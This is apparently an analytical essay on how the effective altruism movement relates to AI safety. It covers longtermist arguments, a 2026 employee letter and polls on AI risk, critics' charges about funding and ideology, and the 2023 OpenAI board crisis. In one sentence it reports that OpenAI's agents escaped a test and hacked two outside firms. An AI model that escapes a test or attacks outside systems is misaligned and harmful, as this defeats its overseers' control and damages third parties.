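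Longtermism would justify much greater sacrifices. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should make enormous sacrifices to reduce the chance of it even slightly. Shulman and Thornley describe a government that cuts Social Security and medical care to pay for existential safety, and builds underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation. Voters would soon remove such a government, so Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to argue in politics for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

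Shulman and Thornley both have ties to effective altruism. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Their paper shows that the argument doesn't need a longtermist premise, but it isn't evidence that people far from the movement find the argument convincing.

### Who else is worried?

Many of the best-known people who worry about AI came to the subject as computer scientists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing the neural networks behind today's systems, and both said in 2023 that recent progress had made them much more worried. That year, they and Stuart Russell signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. It gives no reason for the concern, so a utilitarian, someone worried about their grandchildren and the head of an AI company could all sign it. The signatures show that the concern had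 spread well beyond effective altruism, but not where each person first encountered it. Russell's research centre, for example, had already taken millions of dollars from Good Ventures.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 gives more evidence of people's motives. In it, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A copy of the list that a GitHub user saved the day the letter came out had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

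Seventy of the signatories left comments. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its advantage in AI and wanted any slowdown to bind other countries too. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic worried about jobs, democratic institutions and the environment, while Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that a slowdown might leave a few people in control of AI. Patryk Grzelak of Anthropic wrote that "developing technology shouldn't require a leap of faith for our continued survival." Klaudia Krawiecka of Meta wrote about what we owe future generations, a concern close to longtermism.

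Some signatories, such as Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann, have ties to the movement. Even if EA organisations coordinated the letter, as its opponents claim, Moore's and Surraco's reasons are not effective altruist ones. The letter is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because its signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed it although he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.

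The letter's signatories were not the only ones to raise the idea of slowing AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, usually favors faster progress, but after his company's agents escaped a test and hacked two outside firms, he told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate such pacing, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted online. The lawmakers feared for digital infrastructure and other essential systems.

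Large parts of the American public are worried too. In September 2026 the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico. As The Blaze reported in *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a share that was the same on the right and the left, and another 46 per cent saw a significant or moderate risk that it would. Forty-eight per cent of respondents wanted a pause in AI development (44 per cent on the right and 58 per cent on the left). In a Quinnipiac University poll later that month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival.

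If the Politico figures are even roughly right, well over a hundred million American adults see at least a moderate risk, whereas the movement's 2017 survey drew 1,843 respondents. Still, people can tell a pollster they see a risk without doing anything about it, and both polls followed weeks of warnings from people in the industry. The respondents also worried about different dangers. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents harming humanity on their own. Most want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

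### Where the difference matters

People who agree that AI must not kill everyone can still want very different things. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill warned that if effective altruists recruit people through the fear of death, some recruits will notice how much they personally stand to gain from AI and decide to hurry its development. For example, a man of 70 with fifteen years left to live would gain years on average from a gamble on advanced AI with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone at once and a 90 per cent chance of giving him thirty extra years. A longtermist would refuse that gamble because everyone who might ever live is also at stake.

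A longtermist also worries about futures in which people survive. MacAskill thinks that much of the future's expected value is lost in cases where people keep control of AI but use it to lock in bad values. Someone who just wants her family to live has less reason to care about what happens centuries later. She also has little reason to pay for a refuge from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, since it would do almost nothing for the billions outside. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund such refuges only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them.

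If AI systems can ever suffer, an effective altruist who counts all suffering equally has to care about them too. A person concerned only with human survival could run millions of copies of such a system under constant surveillance and delete them at the first sign of trouble. A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* similarly argues that AI should serve the interests of the 70,000 other species of vertebrates as well as ours.

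The two groups may also disagree about projects with very small chances of success. Alexander calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which good global health charities could save for about $30 million. A donor who counts only people alive today should therefore turn down a $30 million project that offers worse odds. A longtermist could accept much worse odds because so many more lives depend on the outcome. Alexander doubts that longtermists fund projects like that, partly because nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities.

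Even people with the same values and fears disagree about working for AI companies. Many effective altruists have taken jobs at these companies, hoping to make the technology safer from the inside. Others think this is a mistake, because safety staff make a dangerous company look responsible. Who is right depends mostly on how much influence employees have. The signatories of the 2026 letter kept their jobs and asked governments to make a slowdown possible, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence that September.

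There is also a dispute about the harm AI and other things do now. A focus on existential risk "serves as cover for ignoring non-existential risks", argues Karpf, in *against jackpot longtermism*, and he gives inequality, racism and sexism as examples. He has a point about people who rank causes, because ranking means leaving some problems to others. It applies less to a voter who wants rules against both dangerous AI and discriminatory AI, though even she may find that politicians have time for only one of them. (Critics who use the acronym TESCREAL go further and trace both the fear of AGI and the pursuit of it to the same set of ideologies.)

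### One movement or several?

If someone can share the goal without the philosophy, perhaps work on existential risk should have its own movement, as some effective altruists proposed in 2022. They argued that talk of the far future puts off people who would gladly help prevent a pandemic or an AI disaster, and that talk of AI puts off people who joined effective altruism to fight poverty. *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* later suggested that AI safety should grow among AI researchers and that effective altruism should grow in its other causes.

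Several commenters on that post agreed. One had met someone at a 2023 conference in London who hadn't known that effective altruists discussed AI safety there until somebody suggested going. Others with the same interest may never have heard about it. Another commenter feared that people who couldn't find work in other causes would switch to AI for the funding, without being convinced that it mattered most. A third pointed out that governments were hiring, so AI safety was no longer so neglected, and that many safety workers who call themselves effective altruists don't care about comparing causes and simply want to stop a danger they expect soon.

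People who prefer to keep AI safety and effective altruism in one movement reply that this has worked. Many effective altruists joined because of global poverty, dismissed AI risk at first and changed their minds after years of argument. A movement devoted to existential risk would probably never have recruited them. Some also argue that if people who try to do the most good keep ending up in AI safety, hiding the connection to make the cause more popular would mislead newcomers.

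MacAskill has another reason to teach people the goal before the cause. In his reply to Alexander, he recalled that environmentalists in the 1970s campaigned against nuclear power, and that their successors still hate one of the best sources of clean energy. Someone recruited only to stop AI may likewise keep campaigning, or drift away, if AI turns out to be less dangerous than it seemed, while an effective altruist should look for the next problem. MacAskill proposed promoting both longtermism and existential risk to see which caught on.

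Effective altruism is useful as an umbrella movement for people who are still choosing a cause, but those who have already chosen AI safety don't need it. One commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* compared the movement to a university, where people find out what they want to work on and then leave. People can already complete training programmes in AI safety without joining the movement. It is harder to become independent in funding. As long as Coefficient Giving dominates philanthropy for AI safety, a separate AI safety movement would have to ask it for most of its budget.

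## Why do some critics say the movement and the cause cannot be separated?

Critics of effective altruism often start from that dependence on one funder. They argue that because the movement pays for most of the research, trains many of the researchers and helps advise governments, it has also decided what everyone else worries about. In their view, a cause that shares its donors and staff with the movement is separate in name only. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from effective altruists themselves.

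### Who sets the agenda?

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), she wrote that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. Some funders of safety research had also invested in AI companies. Gebru thought the research served those investors and ignored the people harmed by existing systems.

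Funders can steer researchers. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, told the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon for *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023) that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present their subjects as catastrophic risks, explicitly to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that the funder had never paid it to work on existential risk. Roel Dobbe, who was studying at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy's money arrived there, told Bordelon that he now calls his field "systems safety" because "AI safety" has become "a tainted word".

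Connell's account is one person's, and her former employer disputes it. But researchers everywhere shape their proposals to suit funders, and for years AI safety had only one very large funder. Gebru's argument is weaker when she speaks of AI research as a whole. Open Philanthropy could redirect a field of about four hundred people, but it had no such influence over Google or Meta, which paid their own researchers. Her charge about the race is stronger, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic, which took early money from EA donors.

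Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Michael Levine, denied that the movement worked for the companies. He told Politico that people inspired by effective altruism were warning about AI before the current companies existed, and that many grantees supported strong regulation over industry's objections. Andrea Miotti, who worked at Conjecture, a company that itself fears superintelligence, disagreed. He thought close ties to the companies had made this branch of the movement "very subservient to the AI companies". If Miotti is right, the problem is those ties, and people who fear extinction have as much reason as Gebru to object to them.

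### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, made a broader argument in DAIR's 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope to spread new kinds of minds through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The paper argues that the pursuit of AGI grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and that racist and ableist attitudes from that tradition are still widespread among people pursuing AGI. It also argues that companies use the language of safety to escape accountability for the harm their systems do.

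The claimed lineage starts with the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading British eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism". Globaia's digest of the paper dates the word to 1957 and the organised movement to the late 1980s. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) explains that Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to control who had children, while later ones put their hopes in genetic technology. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the later wave and treat the other ideologies as related to it. They want engineers to give up on AGI and build testable systems with well-defined tasks.

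In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres described how the acronym TESCREAL came about. Nick Bostrom, for example, helped found longtermism, had close ties to the rationalists, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Describing such connections for every person in the paper was unmanageable, so Torres and Gebru used one word instead.

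Much of this history is sound. Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute and was not a critic of it, traced many of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas to the extropians' mailing list. But we can't infer what people believe now from the history of their ideas. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were both eugenicists, but a hospital statistician's use of correlation isn't evidence of sharing their aims. Gebru and Torres need evidence about people working today. Globaia's digest includes the caveat that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described.

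In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a blogger in the EA community, argues that Torres often forgets that caveat. Brennan grants that the term helps outsiders notice what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. The mistake is to infer that someone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds the others, since many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

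Torres has argued that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less identical". A dispute about how fast to reach that future may well seem minor to someone who doesn't want it, but a legislator voting on a bill to slow AI development has to decide that question. Knowing that Yudkowsky and Andreessen are both "TESCREALists" doesn't help her predict which of them will support the bill.

Torres also fears that people who expect paradise will think any means are justified. Brennan replies that Torres is mostly complaining about fundraising, advising governments and learning to talk to journalists, which all movements do. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, is the obvious counterexample. Brennan points out that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud, but that doesn't rule out their reasoning having influenced his.

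### Were malaria nets the bait?

In the Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses the movement's founders of deceiving people by using global poverty to attract donors and recruits when they had cared about AI from the beginning. She draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a "public-facing EA" concerned with poverty from a "core EA" concerned with existential risk. Most of the evidence is what effective altruists wrote to one another on internet forums.

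Two posts by MacAskill, then named Crouch, are important because he was a founder of the movement. In June 2012 he wrote on Felicifia, a utilitarian forum, that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animal suffering, then hear the arguments about existential risk and often accept them. That November he wrote on LessWrong that people who think about effective altruism commonly come to see existential risk as one of the most important causes. He added that saving a life in a poor country was still good, but that if you take the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing it matters far more than relieving poverty.

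Neither post contains a plan to hide anything. MacAskill was writing publicly, under his own name, about how people changed their minds. At the end of her article, Weiss-Blatt again quotes him as writing that poverty relief "is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation", but this time she leaves out the condition about taking the arguments seriously, which makes a remark about what some arguments imply look like a confession.

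Other posts are harder to defend. In a 2011 discussion with a high-school student about the careers project that became 80,000 Hours, someone Weiss-Blatt identifies as an influential figure in Giving What We Can advised the project to talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2015 Scott Alexander wrote that even people like him who supported AI charities agreed they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Yudkowsky argued that only "sending money to Africa" is immediately recognisable as good, so AI should not be the movement's public face.

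Some members were unhappy about this. Brennan, who later defended the movement against Torres, complained in 2017 that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductory articles full of examples about poverty. Sam Hilton, who had organised EA groups, felt that a career coach at 80,000 Hours had a hidden agenda to push him towards AI.

Weiss-Blatt also cites the movement's 2017 survey, which found that newcomers typically start with poverty and take up other causes later. Either a bait-and-switch or honest persuasion would produce that pattern. She treats the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2018 description of its recruitment "funnel" as further proof. But the sentence she quotes, about getting a few people all the way through, concerns how deeply people get involved and doesn't mention AI.

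Broader evidence also counts against a plan to deceive donors. Money that donors gave for malaria nets bought malaria nets. In 2021 the movement was still spending hundreds of millions of dollars on global health, a large sum if that work was only meant to attract donors. The movement did not hide its interest in AI from the Vox journalist who attended its 2015 conference, and a 2019 guide for members recommended mentioning a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled. However, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said it would make sense to drop nearly all the work outside longtermism if the movement had not made implicit promises to the outside world.

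MacAskill's posts show that some effective altruists thought AI mattered most and advised others to play it down in public. A newcomer who read only the introductory material could reasonably feel misled. Weiss-Blatt's claim that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead people needs much stronger evidence than these posts provide.

### Advisers, fellows and think tanks

In March 2023 the British government's white paper on AI mentioned existential risk only briefly, describing it as "high impact, low probability". Within six months the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced an international summit on AI safety and set up a taskforce. In September Politico reported that advisers sympathetic to effective altruism's concerns, along with Sunak's contact with the AI companies, had helped to change the government's mind. Ian Hogarth, an investor in Anthropic who had written a widely read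 article about "God-like AI", chaired the taskforce. Matt Clifford, who was organising the summit, had urged people at an EA conference to consider joining the government.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's October findings about fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had chosen three senators to lead work on AI legislation, and each had one of the fellows. Another, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI.

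Bordelon's December report added the RAND Corporation, a think tank that played a crucial part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and "a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny had also been on Horizon's advisory board, and he was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until the end of 2023, as VentureBeat reported.

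| Recipient | Role in policy | Reported money from EA-linked donors |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Partner of the British taskforce | $5.2 million |
| Alignment Research Center | Its evaluations team was another partner | $6 million, including $1.25 million from FTX that it promised to return |
| David Krueger, Cambridge | Researcher on the taskforce | $1 million |
| RAND | Helped to draft Biden's order | More than $15 million in 2023 |
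| Horizon | Placed fellows in government | $2.9 million to start, and $11.8 million in 2023 |

Lazzaro called this influence covert, which is only partly fair. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such fellows, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy named Open Philanthropy as Horizon's first funder in a profile of the year-old institute. But Horizon has also taken millions of dollars from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from many wealthy people in technology, so outsiders can't tell from the foundation's name alone whose money it was. A voter who wrote to her senator about AI probably didn't know who was paying the aide who read the letter.

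Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for ideology, and lets the offices that host them direct their work. It has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight still sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies that matter to their funder. Choosing only people who want to work on AI policy could influence Congress even without screening for ideology.

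The British government denied that effective altruism had much influence on its policy, and said Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Politico that groups like his had lobbied for years without getting better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. His colleague Luke Kemp, who doesn't identify with the movement, had opposed sending staff into government, arguing that people so closely connected to the bodies they want to regulate can't regulate them fairly.

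This reporting is much better evidence of who paid whom than of what the money changed. RAND is the strongest case of influence because its own chief executive claimed it, although people who run think tanks have an incentive to claim influence. The evidence about the fellows is weaker. Open Philanthropy and top AI companies funded two of Senator Mike Rounds's staff members, and he publicly worried about AI-assisted biological war, but he refused to significantly slow American AI companies. Senator Jim Banks, who also hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, and his office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked if the fellow had helped.

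Officials also had other reasons to worry. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, told VentureBeat that officials were tracking AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". In Britain, ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reported that Sunak announced his summit soon after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the statement on extinction. But the Center for AI Safety, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, had organised that statement. The experts' own alarm reached ministers through a group the movement funded, so it is hard to say how much the alarm or the money would have achieved alone.

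The money was also small compared with ordinary lobbying spending. Five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, about six times what Good Ventures gave Horizon the following year. EA donors dominated one narrow channel, placing AI specialists in government offices, when few others were paying for it.

### Can arithmetic override rights?

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, objects more to the movement's reasoning than to its money. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they accuse longtermists and effective altruists of treating superintelligence as inevitable, presenting guesses as measurements, and passing off one moral theory as neutral.

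The last of these accusations is the most serious. Suppose a government could reduce the risk of extinction slightly by imprisoning a thousand innocent people. If it multiplies even a tiny reduction by trillions of future lives, the prisoners hardly count. Someone who believes in rights thinks the government may not imprison them, however large the expected benefit. Müller and Spielkamp argue that the mathematics looks impartial only because dignity and justice are hard to put into it. They conclude that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method.

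This is a good objection to strong longtermism, but most of the case for preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on that view. Shulman and Thornley's calculation leaves out future generations. Someone who believes in rights can also object, without any such calculation, to companies that risk people's lives without their consent. Brennan notes that, in practice, large EA funders split their money between people alive now and people in the future.

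Critics who object to false precision are right that the probabilities are personal judgements, unlike the odds of a coin toss. But governments have to make such judgements whenever they prepare for something new. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy told Bordelon that people had once called its work on pandemics speculative too, and that when COVID came "we wished we had done more sooner". Müller and Spielkamp make a similar judgement themselves. They think human rights violations could erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against existential threats, and they consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They give no numbers, so it is hard to see how to check this.

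The weakest charge is determinism, the belief that AI development is inevitable. One of the paper's examples is an article in which Yudkowsky demands that governments shut AI development down, which would make little sense if he thought it was inevitable. The charge fits Altman better, since he has spoken as if AGI were a matter of engineering.

Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that AI companies like talking about extinction because it costs them nothing now, whereas rules about discrimination or energy use would cost them something. Whether they are right depends on the remedy for extinction risk, since a licensing system might protect the leading companies from competitors, while a pause would cost them a great deal. Müller and Spielkamp end up separating the cause from the movement, because they say that people can care about future generations without the "moral mathematics".

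### Funded, skewed or unreal?

Critics and their readers often conflate three claims: that effective altruism funded AI safety, that it skewed the priorities of the field and of governments, and that the danger from AI is therefore unreal. Grant records confirm the first claim.

The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Congressman Ted Lieu told Bordelon that very few of the people warning him about existential threats also asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says that existential concerns often eclipsed material harms in the policy fights of 2023. Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the movement, told Bordelon that Washington could deal with both, but in the same conversation he called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from regulating AI. The political scientist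 Ian Bremmer told VentureBeat that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk looks insignificant.

Still, it is hard to show that concern about extinction displaced concern about present harms. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the AI field's focus on AGI has caused controversy instead of helping researchers agree on goals, but companies that want to sell AGI have promoted that focus at least as much as people who fear it. The AI Now Institute describes how Washington later turned against regulation in general, and how in fifteen months Altman went from calling it "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. Rules against biased systems would have had trouble passing then even if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would compare the time legislators spent on facial recognition or privacy before and after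 2023, in places where EA-linked groups were active and places where they were not.

The third claim doesn't follow from the other two. A funder's interests are a reason to check research more carefully, but they can't make its conclusions false. The relevant evidence is about what AI systems can do. For example, when a study by researchers funded by Open Philanthropy suggested that chatbots could help people make bioweapons, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected that people could find the same information with Google. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said in 2024 that large language models posed no existential threat. Both were describing the models of their day, so their objections have to be tested again on every new generation.

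Few of the movement's best-known critics make the third claim. Müller and Spielkamp take the long-term risks seriously. Torres has written that a global catastrophe will almost certainly happen eventually if technology keeps advancing at its current rate, and supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research.

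## What happened when effective altruists sat on OpenAI's board?

OpenAI was the first leading AI company that people close to effective altruism helped oversee as directors. From 2017 to 2023, its board always had at least one member with strong ties to the movement. In November 2023, two such members and two other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and the two directors with ties to the movement had agreed to leave the board. Many commentators attributed the firing to the movement's beliefs, but the directors said the reason was Altman's lack of candour. Several people involved have since testified about it under oath.

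### A $30 million seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year. This was more than five times the size of the grant that started Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old, had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

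Open Philanthropy reasoned that safety research would need to be part of the organisations building the most advanced AI, because the best researchers worked there, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. A funder with a role inside one of them could make safety work more respectable, get to know leading researchers and learn which ways of reducing risk were likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy also thought that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any charity that only studied the dangers. It was willing to pay a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

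When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement between them, though it expected some in future.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing this, but it had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI one of the two leading groups, so OpenAI's own employees may have helped recommend OpenAI.

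Critics asked at the time what OpenAI was getting from the deal. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money didn't mean much to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. This argument depends on OpenAI not needing the money. Ten million dollars a year pays for quite a few researchers, but Open Philanthropy itself noted that OpenAI had significant other funding.

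Open Philanthropy planned to judge the partnership by whether it concretely changed what OpenAI did, which is hard to establish. Defenders of the grant say Karnofsky made room on the board for safety concerns and got other leaders to spend time on them, but they concede that one director's influence is very difficult to isolate. In 2019, while he was a director, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and began taking investors' money. Nobody outside the boardroom knows whether he improved the terms. Amodei and several colleagues then left to found Anthropic, and Karnofsky, who was married to one of its founders, gave up his seat at OpenAI in 2021.

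### Toner and McCauley

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018, while Karnofsky was on it. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. The dates are consistent with some effective altruists' assumption that he picked both women, but Open Philanthropy's account of the grant does not mention a right to choose later directors.

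Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) detailed McCauley and Toner's other ties to the movement. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, and MacAskill had named her that year as one of the movement's "senior figures". Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funds. They also sat together on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, had much weaker ties, although Semafor counted him as a third director with deep ones. He had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, was on the board of Moskovitz's software company, and had voiced similar concerns about AI.

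OpenAI had told a journalist in September 2023 that "none of our board members are effective altruists", and that their contact with the movement was mostly about AI safety. The Daily Beast said the denial was quickly debunked. It could be literally true if neither Toner nor McCauley used the label, but it was misleading. OpenAI's description of their contact fits Toner reasonably well, because her ties came mainly through jobs in AI policy. It doesn't fit McCauley, because Effective Ventures ran organisations for the whole movement, not just for people worried about AI.

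### The board's powers

On paper OpenAI's directors could do almost anything. The nonprofit controlled the company that sold ChatGPT, and the directors controlled the nonprofit. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but held a minority stake and had no seat on the board. In an ordinary company, angry shareholders can vote the directors out, but a nonprofit has no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained to a jury in 2026 that a nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission. They choose and evaluate the chief executive, and may dismiss one who isn't advancing that mission. (Elon Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony is hardly controversial.)

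OpenAI's bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without a warning or a formal meeting. A majority became easier to reach during 2023, when three directors left, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, that left three employees on the board (Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo).

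When the board shrank from nine directors to six, a majority fell from five votes to four, the number that voted to dismiss Altman. Toner and McCauley could not remove him alone, and even with D'Angelo they needed one of the employees on the board, Sutskever, who was willing. He testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it hadn't been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

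### Five days in November

The public part of the quarrel began with an October 2023 academic paper in which Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something as capable. They contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. Altman met Toner to complain, according to a New York Times report summarised in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased some of the paper better.

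Altman then approached other directors about replacing Toner. He falsely told one director that another wanted her out at once, according to two people familiar with the discussions who spoke to Time. Someone who knew Altman's side of the story conceded to the New Yorker that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied that he had tried to manipulate anyone. Altman had a real grievance, because few companies would be pleased to see a director praise a competitor's caution at their expense. Sutskever thought publishing the paper was close to obviously inappropriate, and at one point supported removing her.

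Some of OpenAI's leaders also wanted more distance from the movement, whose best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had just been convicted of fraud. Two days before the firing, executives discussed this in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. The Wall Street Journal reported that they feared the press would portray them as, in one executive's words, "a bunch of effective altruists". A senior executive wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence".

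On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to The Verge (2026). They told Altman on a video call around noon the next day. The board's public statement was mostly about Murati's qualifications. It gave one reason for the dismissal, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications", but no examples. Larks (2023) posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum within the hour, in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, and he and three senior researchers resigned that day.

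Executives soon warned the directors that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned, and that its collapse would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that letting the company fall apart could be consistent with the mission. Her answer badly hurt her case with the people in the room, and Altman's supporters have quoted it against her ever since. Legally she had a point, because the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's purpose and not to the survival of a business.

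That weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about a plan to combine the companies under Anthropic's leadership. He didn't know which side had suggested it. He hated the idea, and he remembered the other directors as more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that he could not recall.

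On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, but the directors appointed another chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologised for his part in the firing. Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

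### Was it about ideology?

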